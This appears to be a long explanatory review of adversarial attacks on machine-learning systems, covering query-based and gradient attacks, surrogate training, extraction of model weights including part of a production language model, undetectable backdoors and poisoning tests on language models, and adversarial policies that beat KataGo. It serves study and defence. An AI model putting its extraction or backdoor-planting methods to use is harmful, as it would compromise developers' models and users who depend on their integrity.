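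However, most of those 600,000 swaps would change the meaning or break the grammar. The word version of HotFlip allows only replacements with a similar meaning and the same part of speech. If each of the 20 words has ten acceptable synonyms, only 200 swaps remain. An attacker who can see the target's scores can test them all with one query each, so the restriction removes much of the gradient's advantage.

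TextFooler, a well-known black-box attack, deletes each word in turn to find which ones affect the score most, then tries synonyms for those words. GBDA, a white-box attack, instead gives every position in the text a set of probabilities over the vocabulary, which can be adjusted gradually like the pixels of a picture. It uses the gradient to adjust them, then draws actual words from them.

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere judged gradient attacks on language models still unreliable. Their 2025 paper, *The Attacker Moves Second*, generally recommends search, reinforcement learning and human testers instead.

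### Can full access ever hurt?

It may seem odd to say that an attacker with the weights can lose to one without them, since the first attacker could always ignore the weights. Let $B$ be the set of attacks open to a black-box attacker, $W$ the set open to a white-box attacker, and $s(a)$ the success rate of attack $a$. Every attack in $B$ is also in $W$, so

$$\max_{a \in W} s(a) \ge \max_{a \in B} s(a)$$

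The white-box attacker can also run gradient descent first and then try Square Attack on the pictures where gradient descent failed. This combination fools the target on every picture where either attack alone would have succeeded, so more access can't make an ideal attacker weaker.

The inequality compares the best attack in each set, but a real attacker has to find that attack. Boytsov, Joshi and Condessa (2024), in *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks*, built models that show how hard this can be. They put a small denoising network, the front end, before an ordinary classifier and trained only the front end, with a small learning rate and for at most one pass through the data. They also made ensembles that pick one of three networks at random each time they process a picture. The table shows accuracy on 500 CIFAR-10 pictures for models built from ResNet-18.

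| Target | No attack | Gradient descent | Square Attack | Attack that bypasses the front end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 91% | 0% | 1% | |
| Network with front end | 91% | 88% | 1% | 0% |
| Random ensemble of ordinary networks | 92% | 2% | 76% | |
| Random ensemble with front ends | 91% | 89% | 74% | 3% |

The front end stopped gradient descent but not Square Attack. Choosing among the three networks at random stopped only Square Attack. With random selection, the score can improve merely because a different network answered, so Square Attack keeps changes that don't help. Gradient descent still worked well because the three networks had the same design, and the changes it found fooled all of them.

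Together, the two tricks defeated both attacks. Boytsov and colleagues then combined AutoAttack's gradient attacks, averaged over the randomness, with Square Attack, and the model was still 70% accurate. An evaluator who ran only these standard tools might have called the model robust.

The attack in the last column uses the weights and knowledge of the model's design. Because the front end barely changes the image, the attacker ignores it and computes the gradient of the classifier behind it, much as Athalye and colleagues did with other clean-up steps. This reduced accuracy to 3%. Boytsov and colleagues therefore distinguish an attacker who can only obtain gradients from one who also knows how the model is built.

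Knowing the design can also help an attacker build a surrogate. Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, tested a classifier that adds noise to the picture and combines predictions from several of its layers with an unusual voting rule. Its accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 61.8% under AutoAttack and 54.0% under a long run of plain gradient descent. Zhang and colleagues then copied the model, replaced the voting rule with a simple average, attacked the copy and sent the results to the original. Accuracy fell to 32.6%, and then to 11.3% when they averaged over the noise and made other improvements. This was a transfer attack, but only someone with the target's weights could have built such a close surrogate.

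Attackers can make mistakes in these tests too. An earlier version of that evaluation contained an error that allowed changes ten times larger than the budget, and one of the defence's designers found the mistake. Zhang and colleagues corrected the results and now recommend saving the attacked pictures and checking them with a separate program.

An attacker who has the weights but spends all their time on gradient descent can do worse than one who can only search by trial and error. A short run of Square Attack would have exposed the gradient masking in the single network with a front end, though not in the random ensemble.

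## Can answers alone be turned into a model of the target?

An attacker with only query access can collect the target's answers, build a model that gives the same answers, and follow that model's gradient instead of relying on trial and error. The number of answers needed ranges from a handful to more than anyone could collect.

### Training a surrogate on the target's labels

Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, attacked classifiers of handwritten digits using only their labels. The attacker had 100 to 150 pictures of their own. Asking the target to label random noise didn't help, because surrogates trained on those labels failed to learn. Papernot and colleagues therefore used the surrogate to choose the queries:

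1. Send the starting pictures to the target and record its labels.
2. Train a surrogate on the labelled pictures.
3. From each picture $x$ that the target labelled $c$, make a new picture

$$x_{new} = x + \lambda \cdot \mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x F_c(x)\right)$$

4. Send the new pictures to the target, add them to the set with their labels, and return to step 2.

Here $F_c$ is the surrogate's score for label $c$, and $\lambda$ is a step size of 0.1. The new pictures lie in directions where the surrogate's score changes quickly, so they show where the target's labels change too. The set doubles every round, so 100 pictures grow to 6,400 in six rounds.

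A surrogate can be useful for an attack even if it is mediocre at the task. Papernot and colleagues attacked a network hosted by MetaMind, a company that trained classifiers automatically. They uploaded 50,000 digits, and MetaMind trained a network of unknown design that was 95.0% accurate. Their surrogate, which started from 150 digits, was only 81.2% accurate, but one-step adversarial examples built on it with a budget of 0.3 fooled the target 84.2% of the time. When they started from 100 digits drawn on a laptop trackpad instead, the surrogate's accuracy fell to 67.0%, but the attack still succeeded 78.7% of the time.

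They then attacked digit classifiers that they had trained on Amazon's and Google's services. The table shows how often each service mislabelled 10,000 adversarial examples. In the last row, the attacker reversed the direction of the step from time to time and, in later rounds, made new pictures from only a random selection of the existing ones to reduce the number of queries. Papernot and colleagues also used this sampling in their work on transfer between different kinds of model.

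| Queries | Amazon, neural network surrogate | Amazon, logistic regression surrogate | Google, neural network surrogate | Google, logistic regression surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 87.44% | 96.19% | 84.50% | 88.94% |
| 6,400 | 96.78% | 96.43% | 97.17% | 92.05% |
| 2,000, chosen more carefully | 95.68% | 95.83% | 91.57% | 97.72% |

The attacker produced all 10,000 examples with the 800 queries, an average of 0.08 per example, whereas an attack that searches separately for each picture needs at least one query per picture.

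These were easy targets, though. Amazon's classifier was a logistic regression, and so was one of the surrogates. Each digit image has only 784 pixels, and a budget of 0.3 lets the attacker turn white pixels clearly grey. Papernot and colleagues expected larger inputs and more complex models to require more queries.

Training a surrogate on the target's answers also gets around gradient masking, because the surrogate learns the target's labels without copying its misleading gradient. Papernot and colleagues adversarially trained a digit classifier with a budget of 0.15 and attacked it with a budget of 0.3. The one-step attack succeeded on 10.1% of pictures with the target's own gradient and on 38.5% with the surrogate's. When they trained the target with a budget of 0.3, the gap nearly disappeared, with rates of 0.9% and 1.3%.

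### Solving for the weights

Model extraction can also aim for an exact copy. Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, started with logistic regression for two classes, which turns a weighted sum of $d$ inputs into a confidence score:

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot x + \beta)}}$$

An attacker who sees $p$ can undo the last step:

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = w \cdot x + \beta$$

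Each query gives one linear equation in the $d$ weights and the constant $\beta$. With $d + 1$ suitable queries, the attacker can solve for all of them.

For the classifier with four weights, the five queries that revealed the signs of the weights also reveal their values. Dividing each change in score by the 0.1 change in the input gives the weights, which are 0.5, −1, 0.25 and 2. The original score then shows that the constant is zero, so this attacker would learn nothing more by reading the weights directly.

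Tramèr and colleagues tested the method on models they had trained in their own Amazon accounts. They copied a digit classifier with 650 queries in 70 seconds and a model of census data with 1,485 queries in 149 seconds. Both copies gave the same outputs as the originals on every input tested. Google's minimum price at the time was 50 cents per thousand queries, so 1,485 queries would have cost about 74 cents there.

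When a service returned only labels, the attacks still produced copies that agreed with the target on more than 99% of possible inputs, but some needed up to 100 times as many queries. An attacker who solves equations also has to know their form. *I Know What You Trained Last Summer* (2022), a survey of model theft, lists knowing the target's architecture as a requirement for this attack.

### Finding the kinks in a neural network

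Many neural networks use the ReLU function, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. The output of such a network consists of straight pieces that meet at kinks, and at each kink one neuron switches on or off.

Take a network with one input and one hidden neuron, $f(x) = 3\max(0, 2x - 1)$. Queries at 0.2 and 0.3 both return 0, while queries at 0.8 and 1.0 return 1.8 and 3. An attacker who knows there is only one kink can work out from these four answers that the slope changes from 0 to 6 at $x = 0.5$. The attacker can't tell whether the weights are 3 and 2 or 6 and 1, but the function is the same either way.

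When a network has many inputs, crossing a first-layer neuron's kink changes the gradient by a multiple of that neuron's weights. An attacker can use these changes to recover the first layer, work out what it computes, and continue to the next. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov, 2020) used about 3 million queries to extract a digit-recognition network with 100,000 weights. The copy's output never differed from the original's by more than about 3 parts in 100 million. In 2024, Carlini and another group extended the approach to targets that return only labels and recovered nearly a million weights from a CIFAR-10 network.

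Large language models are far bigger, but their last layer has a useful regularity. It turns an internal list of $h$ numbers into one logit for each word or word fragment in the vocabulary:

$$z = W\phi(x)$$

If $h$ is 2 and the vocabulary has five entries, every answer is a list of five numbers formed by combining the two columns of $W$. Once the attacker has two independent answers, every later one is a combination of those two, which reveals that $h$ is 2. The answers also determine $W$, except for the choice of internal coordinates.

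Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, used this to recover the last layer of two OpenAI models, Ada and Babbage, for less than $20. They also found the width of GPT-3.5 Turbo and estimated that recovering its last layer would cost under $2,000. This reveals part of a model's internals, but the last layer alone doesn't give an attacker the gradient with respect to the input.

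### Using the answers to choose among surrogates

Most attackers don't need to copy a whole network. A hybrid attacker can start with ready-made surrogates and use the target's answers only to correct them or choose among them.

In *Transferability of White-box Perturbations*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2024) attacked image recognition services from Amazon, Microsoft, Baidu and Tencent. Their method adds a little noise to the picture, randomly picks a surrogate model and a limit on the perturbation's size, runs a white-box attack on the surrogate and sends the result to the target. If the target mislabels the picture, the method becomes more likely to pick that surrogate again and lowers the size limit for later attempts.

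The noise matters because the white-box attack finds a different adversarial example with each noisy copy. In a separate test, trying up to five copies raised the success rate of a momentum attack by an average of 9.6 percentage points and took about two queries per picture on CIFAR-10.

The full attack succeeded on about 90% of pictures with an average of 200 queries, which would cost between 6 and 30 cents at the prices Shen and colleagues list for commercial services. They estimate that earlier hybrid attacks need thousands or tens of thousands of queries, and that label-only attacks without surrogates need tens of thousands to a million. The surrogates' weights never change during this attack. The attacker learns only which surrogate resembles the target and how small a change to the picture will fool the target.

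### A hybrid attack with a guarantee

In *Contract And Conquer*, Chistyakova and Pautov (2026) retrain the surrogate during the attack and prove that, under certain conditions, the attack must succeed. The attacker first trains a surrogate on the target's labels for 300 pictures, made up of the picture under attack and 299 similar ones. The attacker then finds an adversarial example for the surrogate and sends it to the target. If the target isn't fooled, the attacker adds the example to the training set with the target's label, retrains the surrogate and searches a smaller region around that example.

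The proof assumes that the surrogate gives every training picture the same label as the target, by a margin $\varepsilon$, and that its scores change at a rate of at most $\gamma$. It also assumes that the attacker finds an adversarial example for the surrogate in every round. The distance between consecutive examples shrinks each round to at most $t$ times the previous distance. Eventually, two consecutive examples are less than $\varepsilon/\gamma$ apart, too close for the surrogate to label them differently.

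The surrogate gives the newer example a wrong label, so it must give the older one the same wrong label. But the older example is in the training set, where the surrogate's labels match the target's. The target must therefore have mislabelled the older example already. If the search starts within a distance $\delta$ of the original picture, this happens once the number of rounds reaches about

$$\frac{\ln(\delta\gamma/\varepsilon)}{\ln(1/t)}$$

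Chistyakova and Pautov used $\delta = 0.125$ and $t = 0.99$. With made-up values of 0.1 for the margin and 10 for the maximum rate, the formula gives about 250 rounds. Raising the maximum rate to 1,000 increases this to about 710.

The guarantee depends heavily on the assumption that the surrogate is always vulnerable. For some pictures, the target has no adversarial example within the budget, so no attack can succeed. If the surrogate copied the target well on those pictures, it would eventually have no adversarial example either, and the guarantee would no longer apply. Chistyakova and Pautov suggest weakening this assumption in future work.

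In their experiments, the attack succeeded on all 100 ImageNet pictures for each of two undefended networks, with an average of about 490 queries. It had a limit of 500, of which 300 went on the starting set, so it may often have succeeded before the guarantee took effect. The changes were also large. With label-only feedback, the largest change to any number averaged 0.153 on ResNet-50. (These distances may be on a doubled scale, because the paper lists 0.250 for Square Attack, whose budget was 0.125. Even half of 0.153 exceeds the 0.05 used in many of the earlier experiments.)

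The comparison with Square Attack is also doubtful. Chistyakova and Pautov report that Square Attack fooled a vision transformer, ViT-B, on only 26% of pictures within 500 queries. In Krone and colleagues' tests, it almost never failed on a similar network and usually needed far fewer queries, even with a smaller budget.

### Attacks that build no model

Square Attack shows how much an attacker can do without modelling the target. It uses the target's answers only to keep track of the best image so far and how well that image did.

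The best picture contains some information about the target. On a linear classifier, for instance, a successful search tends to move each input in the direction set by the sign of its weight. But Square Attack never uses this information to predict the target's answer to a query it hasn't sent, as a model of the target would.

| Attack | What it keeps from the answers | Useful for the next picture? |
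|---|---|---|
| Square Attack | The best picture so far and its result | No |
| HopSkipJump | The current picture and an estimate of the boundary's direction there | No |
| RIBA | A small network that predicts results for one picture | No |
| Surrogate trained on labels | A network that imitates the target | Yes |
| Equation solving | The target's weights, or equivalent ones | Yes |

An attacker can therefore use queries either to refine an attack directly or to train a surrogate model. For one picture and an undefended target, there is little reason to build a surrogate, since Square Attack often succeeds within a few dozen queries. An attacker with 10,000 pictures can use the same surrogate for all of them, and can search for the attacks on it without the target's owner seeing.

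### When code reveals what queries can't

Obfuscation means rewriting a program so that it does the same thing but is hard to understand. Ideally, someone with the rewritten code could learn only what they could have learned by running the program. *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs* (Barak, Goldreich and colleagues, 2010; first presented in 2001) proved that no method can achieve this for every program.

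Their proof begins with two programs that share two long random passwords, $\alpha$ and $\beta$:

- Program $C$ returns $\beta$ if its input is $\alpha$, and zeros otherwise.
- Program $D$ takes another program as its input, runs it on $\alpha$, and returns 1 if the result is $\beta$ and 0 otherwise.

Suppose someone may have replaced $C$ with a program $Z$ that always returns zeros. An attacker who can only send queries has to guess $\alpha$ to detect the replacement. If $\alpha$ has 128 bits, there are about $3.4 \times 10^{38}$ possibilities, and a billion guesses a second for a century would have about a one in $10^{20}$ chance of finding it. Querying $D$ doesn't help, because $D$ returns 1 only for a program that already produces $\beta$ from $\alpha$.

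An attacker with the code gives the first program to $D$ as input, and $D$ returns 1 if that program is $C$ and 0 if it is $Z$. The attacker can do this without understanding the code. No rewriting can prevent the test from working, because a rewritten $C$ must still return $\beta$ when $D$ runs it on $\alpha$. Barak and colleagues then combined the two programs into one, with an extra input that selects which part to run.

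They describe their counterexample as somewhat contrived. But under standard cryptographic assumptions, such as the difficulty of factoring large numbers, the result holds even for shallow circuits of threshold gates. A threshold gate adds up weighted inputs and checks whether the total reaches a set value, much like a simple artificial neuron.

Barak and colleagues note that if someone can learn a function exactly from queries, reading its code gives them no further information about it. Tramèr and colleagues' logistic regressions are examples of such functions.

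A classifier can fall anywhere between these extremes. Suppose a developer adds a rule to an image classifier that changes the label whenever the lowest bits of $k$ chosen colour values match a password. Every picture then has an adversarial example within 1/255 of it. An attacker who can read the rule needs no queries. An attacker who knows which values matter but not the password needs about $2^{k-1}$ queries on average, assuming the picture has no easier weakness. That is 512 for ten bits and about $1.7 \times 10^{38}$ for 128. The developer can make this gap as large as they like by increasing $k$, so no upper limit on the value of inside knowledge holds for every target, and a useful limit has to assume something about how the target was made.

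### Backdoors that only their maker can use

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) showed that a dishonest developer can put such a gap into a trained classifier by adding a backdoor, a hidden rule that lets someone change the classifier's output with a small change to the input. In the paper's example, a bank pays an outside company to train a model that approves loans. The company could later sell customers a way to get approved by changing the last few digits of the amount they ask for.

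Their simplest backdoor uses a digital signature, which only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone with the matching public key can check. The developer adds a signature checker to the classifier. The checker treats one part of the input as a message and another part as that message's signature. If the signature is valid, the checker overrides the classifier's output. In a picture, a 512-bit signature could fit in the lowest bits of 512 colour values.

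Without the developer's secret key, no efficient search can find any input on which the altered classifier differs from the original. A white-box attacker doesn't have this key, because the weights contain only the public key. Such an attacker may notice the checker in the weights but can't trigger it, even after seeing inputs that other people have used to trigger it.

Goldwasser and colleagues' other constructions hide the backdoor even from someone who has the weights and the training data. One applies to networks with a single hidden layer whose first-layer weights are random and stay fixed. The developer draws these weights from a distribution that looks random but contains a secret direction. Moving an input along that direction reverses the sign of every hidden feature, which changes the label. Telling these weights apart from truly random ones would require solving lattice problems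 that cryptographers believe are infeasible.

This backdoor is easier to copy because its trigger is the same for every input. Anyone who sees an input before and after the change can subtract one from the other and reuse the difference. The construction also doesn't cover networks that train their first layer, as most modern networks do. But it does show a limit of white-box testing. If honest training of this kind produced a perfectly robust classifier, a dishonest developer could produce one in which every input had an adversarial example, and no efficient test could tell the two apart.

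A user can still weaken a backdoor without finding it. Goldwasser and colleagues propose averaging the classifier's output over many noisy copies of the input, which removes the effect of any change much smaller than the noise. A developer who knows the noise level can design the backdoor around a larger change. Adding more noise would counter this, but it makes the classifier less accurate.

How a developer plants the backdoor also limits how well they can hide it. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considers attackers who plant a backdoor only by choosing the labels of some training examples. If training on those examples teaches a model to recognise the trigger, a defender with equally many labelled examples can run the same training and obtain a model that recognises it too. If the trigger is too hard to learn from examples, the attacker can't plant the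 backdoor this way. The signature backdoor escapes this limit because its developer writes the checker directly into the network, and the hidden-direction backdoor does so because its developer tampers with the random weights.

Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights. The attacker's success and the defender's ability to reconstruct the trigger rose together when the secret was a single position in the text, but both stayed at chance when it was a cryptographically hard rule. However, the defender needs labelled examples of the trigger, which access to the weights doesn't provide.

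Kaneko's reasoning also helps explain why surrogates trained on the target's answers work. An ordinary classifier learned its task from labelled pictures, so an attacker who collects enough of its labels for similar pictures can usually train a model that agrees with it on most of them. This doesn't reveal the weaknesses peculiar to one network, such as those in Nakkiran's experiment.

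## Do the findings carry over to game-playing programs, brains and human perception?

In the game of Go, two players take turns placing stones on a board, and the player who controls more of it wins. KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, plays better than the best humans. An attacker can change its input only by making legal moves, not by making small changes like those made to an image's pixels. Even so, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program that loses to amateurs but beats KataGo almost every time.

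### What the attacker could ask KataGo

KataGo's network takes a board position and returns a probability for each possible next move, along with an estimate of the chance of winning. Before each move, KataGo searches through likely continuations and uses the network to judge the positions it reaches. Each position examined counts as one "visit". Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo plays like a weak professional without search, and better than any human when it uses more than 128 visits per move.

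The attackers could send the network any position and read its output. They didn't use its weights or gradient, although the weights are public. They call this gray-box access, but research on image classifiers would call it a score-based query attack.

The attacking program, or adversary, has its own small network, which starts with random weights. It plays KataGo again and again and learns only from its own moves. It also searches before each move. Whenever it is the adversary's turn in an imagined continuation, the search follows the move $c$ with the highest value of

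$$\bar{V}(c) + \alpha\, \pi(c)\, \frac{\sqrt{S(x) - 1}}{1 + S(c)}$$

Here $x$ is the position before the move, and $\bar{V}(c)$ is the average estimated value of the positions already examined after move $c$. The adversary's network gives move $c$ the probability $\pi(c)$, and $\alpha$ is a constant. $S(x)$ and $S(c)$ count the positions examined so far after $x$ and after $c$, leaving out unfinished ones where it is KataGo's turn. The first term favours moves that have looked good so far, and the second favours promising moves that the search has hardly explored.

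An ordinary Go program assumes that its opponent would choose the same moves it would. When the adversary looks ahead, it instead uses KataGo's network to predict KataGo's moves. Suppose a trap wins if KataGo replies at one point and loses if it replies at another. A program that expects the best reply gives the trap a value of zero and avoids it. If KataGo's network gives the bad reply a probability of 90%, the adversary values the trap at 0.9 and sets it.

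This model of KataGo is approximate because it leaves out KataGo's search. Wang and colleagues also ran the full search at each KataGo turn the adversary simulated, which multiplies the computation by the number of visits KataGo uses. They tested both models using an adversary that had trained only against KataGo without search. When KataGo used 8 visits per move, this adversary won 15% of games with the approximate model and 88% with the full one. When KataGo used 16 visits, the adversary won only 8% with the full model.

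An attacker who couldn't see the outputs of KataGo's network would have to learn to predict its moves from its games. Wang and colleagues describe such an attack but didn't test it. A similar attack on simulated control tasks had needed tens of millions of time steps, and they expected Go to need more. They also didn't test an attack that uses KataGo's gradients, so their results don't show how much more an attacker would gain from having the weights.

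### Two ways to beat KataGo

The first adversary wins by getting KataGo to pass too early. A Go player may pass instead of placing a stone, and the game ends when both players pass consecutively. In 247 of 250 games, KataGo passed and lost, although its network had predicted a win by about 135 points on average. Under the computer rules used in these games, the adversary's scattered stones cancelled KataGo's points for the territory around them.

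Human players would have agreed to remove those stones before counting, so some people suspected that KataGo was just following human custom. Wang and colleagues reply that they switched off KataGo's settings for human-style play and used rules it had trained on.

The researchers then changed KataGo so that it couldn't pass when passing might still affect the result. The first adversary lost every game against this version. A second adversary, trained from scratch against it, found a more serious weakness. This adversary builds a small group of stones, lets KataGo surround the group with a ring of stones, and then surrounds the ring. KataGo typically predicts a win with over 99% confidence for most of the game, often until one move before it loses the ring.

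The table shows results against KataGo without the passing rule.

| Adversary | KataGo's visits per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Passing | No search | 99.9% |
| Ring | No search | 100% |
| Ring | 4,096 | 97.3% |
| Ring | 1 million | 82% |
| Ring | 10 million | 72% |

The last two rows come from only 50 games each, because KataGo takes more than an hour per move at 10 million visits, even on high-end home hardware.

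Training the passing adversary took 0.13% of the computing used to train KataGo, and training the ring adversary took 14.0%. The ring adversary played about a million training games. If it made 100 moves per game and examined 600 positions for each move, it examined about 60 billion positions, many of which required a query to KataGo's network. At 1,800 queries per minute, the old limit on Google's image service, 60 billion queries would take more than 60 years. The attack was feasible because the attackers could run their own copy of KataGo. The finished adversary can be reused in new games without retraining, like a surrogate trained on a target's labels.

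The attackers also benefited from having every earlier version of KataGo's network, which its developers had published. An adversary with random weights would lose every game against the full program and learn little. Wang and colleagues therefore trained theirs against a weak early version first and moved to stronger ones as it improved. Someone attacking a closed program wouldn't usually have those versions.

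Some attacks needed no learning, although the idea for them came from watching a trained attacker. Random moves near the edge of the board won 45% of games against the strongest KataGo when it played black without search. They won every game against a version from about a quarter of the way through its training. Like the random stripes in Square Attack, these simple attacks succeed only against easy targets, and none worked well once KataGo searched with at least 4 visits per move.

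Other methods search for game settings that expose a program's weaknesses, instead of training an opponent to exploit them. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes one such method, MADRID, which uses no gradients and works on programs of any design.

Neither adversary is good at Go. Tony Wang, one of the researchers and a novice at Go, beat both of them in games recorded in *Human games* on the attackers' website. He won by more than 250 points against the passing adversary and by 36.5 and 65.5 points against the ring adversary. Both adversaries beat KataGo by exploiting weaknesses particular to it.

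### From KataGo to other programs and to people

Wang and colleagues tested the ring adversary on two other superhuman programs without further training. It won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero (6.1%) and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo (3.5%). Its search used KataGo's network to predict the opponent's moves, so many of those predictions would have been wrong. These win rates are much lower than its 97% against KataGo, but even the best human players almost never beat these programs.

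The attack also transferred imperfectly between versions of KataGo. An adversary trained against either the newest version or an older, weaker one did worse against the other. As the passing adversary kept training against the newest version, its win rate against the older one fell to about 22%. This resembles an image attack that overfits to its surrogate.

Kellin Pelrine, one of the researchers and an expert Go player, got much better results by studying the adversary's games and learning to build the rings himself. He won 14 of 15 games against the strongest bot then available on KGS, a public Go server. He also beat it after giving it a nine-stone head start, with which a human professional would almost never lose. He beat KataGo and Leela Zero when each used 100,000 visits per move. Other players have since used the same method on several more programs.

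Pelrine didn't need the network's weights, its move probabilities or a large number of practice games. He knew that programs of this kind misjudge rings, and he could watch how his opponent responded and adjust. The adversary's win rates on unfamiliar programs therefore understate how widely those programs share the weakness. But finding the weakness in the first place took a great many queries to KataGo. As far as Wang and colleagues know, people had used KataGo for years without finding it.

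### Whether the defences held

KataGo's developers changed its training so that some games, at first 0.08% and later a few tenths of a percent, started from positions that contained rings. The original adversary soon lost almost every game against the new versions. After further training, the adversary won 47% of its games against a May 2023 version that used 4,096 visits.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested later versions of KataGo and two more defences. For the first defence, they took turns training KataGo and the adversary against each other's latest version for nine rounds. For the second, they built a Go program around a vision transformer, because KataGo's developer had suggested that convolutional networks judge groups of stones too locally to understand large rings. They then trained new adversaries against each defended program,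 again using queries but not gradients.

The table shows how often the new adversaries won. The 27% comes from *Beyond the Board*, an account of the work by the research institute FAR.AI.

| Defended program | New attack | Program's visits per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring | 65,536 | 27% |
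| KataGo, May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Ring, from the ninth round | 65,536 | 42% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Ring, trained separately | 512 | 81% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Ring, trained separately | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

In the new "gift" attack, KataGo lets the adversary capture two stones, apparently to take one back. But a rule against repeating an earlier board position forbids the recapture, and the adversary brings a dead group back to life. The mistake involves only a few moves, which helps explain why more search prevents this attack more easily than the ring attack.

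Training the gift adversary took 6% as much computing as training its target. The separately trained ring adversary took less than 5%, but it almost never won when its target searched more deeply. The defences therefore made attacks require more computing but did not remove the weakness.

Tseng and colleagues found that blocking any one known attack took little computation. In the nine-round defence, finding new attacks took 18 times as much computation as defending against them. The new rings differed from the old ones in size, position or the shape of the stones inside. A network that had learned to handle one kind of ring often failed on the next, even though these differences hardly matter to a person.

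The transformer result rules out convolution as the only cause. Without retraining, the original adversary won 2.5% of games against the transformer at 512 visits. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play, in which a program learns by playing against copies of itself. A copy has the same blind spots and may never build a ring that exploits them.

Mixing convolutional and transformer layers may still help. Ju, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, built a network that alternates the two. On 24 existing games by the ring adversary, their measure of the attack's chance of success was 70.4% for a purely convolutional network and 23.9% for the mixed one. Each of the earlier defences also did well until it faced an adversary trained to beat it. This test doesn't show how the mixed network would do against such an adversary, because the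 games came from one trained against KataGo.

### Two ways to drive a neuron

Neuroscientists looking for the image that makes a particular neuron fire fastest face a problem much like the black-box attacker's. They can show an animal an image and count the neuron's electrical pulses, called spikes, but they can't compute a real neuron's gradient. Unlike the attacker, they have no perturbation budget, because the image doesn't have to resemble an original.

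Ponce and colleagues (2019) searched with feedback alone, using neurons in the visual cortex of monkeys. Xiao and Kreiman (2020), in *XDream*, describe the method, which combines a genetic algorithm with a generator, a network that turns a list of numbers into an image:

1. Generate a set of images from different lists and show them to the monkey.
2. Count the neuron's spikes after each image.
3. Keep the lists that produced the strongest responses, mix them and change some of their numbers at random.
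4. Generate new images from the new lists and repeat.

The evolved images made neurons fire more than large numbers of natural images did. The search used no model of the neuron, but the generator gave it a strong prior about images. *Visual prototypes in the ventral stream* (2021) explains that the generator learned to recreate images from the activity of one layer in a classifier called CaffeNet. That layer has 4,096 units, so the search adjusts 4,096 numbers instead of the roughly 150,000 in a colour picture. Most sets of these numbers produce contours, colours and textures, so the search wastes little time on noise. ZOO similarly reduced its search by adjusting a small noise image and enlarging it, but it used much less knowledge of what pictures look like.

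Bashivan and colleagues (2019) instead built a model of each recording site first. They recorded from V4, a middle stage of the visual cortex, in three monkeys. According to *How well do models of visual cortex generalize*, which reuses the recordings, the monkeys saw 640 grey images of objects such as faces, cars and fruit on random backgrounds. The researchers predicted each site's response from the internal activity of AlexNet, an early image classifier. They then used these predictions to design one set of images to make a single site fire strongly, and another to excite one site while keeping others quiet. The designed images could make sites fire faster than natural images had.

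In the terms used for classifiers, this is a transfer attack using a surrogate fitted to the target's responses. The surrogate has a gradient even though the neuron doesn't. But it has to predict responses to patterns very unlike the 640 images used to fit it, and its errors there limit how well the designed images work.

A neuron's responses are much noisier than a classifier's outputs. In the V4 recordings, the researchers showed each image 31 to 51 times and averaged the spike counts from 70 to 170 milliseconds after it appeared. For 640 images, that requires about 20,000 to 33,000 presentations. As a rough illustration, a neuron that averages five spikes in that window typically varies by about two spikes, or 45%, between presentations. Averaging 40 presentations reduces the error to about 7%.

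The model-driven approach can spread this work over many neurons, because showing an image once records a response at every electrode. A feedback-driven search chooses its images for one site, so each new site needs a new search. But it keeps testing images on the real neuron, so it doesn't depend on a model being right.

The evidence doesn't clearly favor either method. Xiao and Kreiman tested the feedback method on units inside artificial networks, where they could run far more trials than an animal would tolerate. It generally found images that excited the units more than those found by brute-force search through existing images, but this test didn't compare it with using a fitted model of the neuron. A later monkey study, *Neuronal tuning aligns dynamically with object and texture manifolds* (2026), ran two feedback-driven searches in parallel with different generators, so it compared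 two priors.

The separate results can't settle the matter either, because the two 2019 experiments used different neurons, images and numbers of presentations. Even the claim "stronger than any natural image" depends on how many natural images the researchers tried. If responses followed a normal distribution, the strongest response to 640 images would typically be about 3 standard deviations above the average, and the strongest to a million nearly 5. A fair test would use the same neurons and number of presentations for both methods.

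Recordings from mice show that the direction of a change matters for real neurons, as it does for classifiers. For each neuron, *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields* (2026) started from the image that excited it most and designed varied images to excite the neuron almost as much. As a control, the researchers changed the most exciting image in random directions. These versions were closer to it than any of the designed images, but produced only 55% as much activity. Szegedy and colleagues had found the same kind of difference with handwritten digits.

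### Images built on networks, shown to people

Researchers can try a transfer attack on people, even though they can't backpropagate through them. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (*Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, 2018) built images to fool several networks at once, as in an ensemble attack. They also made the networks' first processing steps resemble those of the human eye. When people saw each image only briefly, the perturbations shifted their choice of label towards the one the researchers wanted.

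A perturbation might cause mistakes just by making the picture harder to see. To check for this, Elsayed and colleagues also showed people pictures with the perturbation turned upside down, which changes the pixels by the same amount but puts the pattern in the wrong place. These pictures misled people less, so the mistakes came partly from the pattern itself and not just from the loss of quality.

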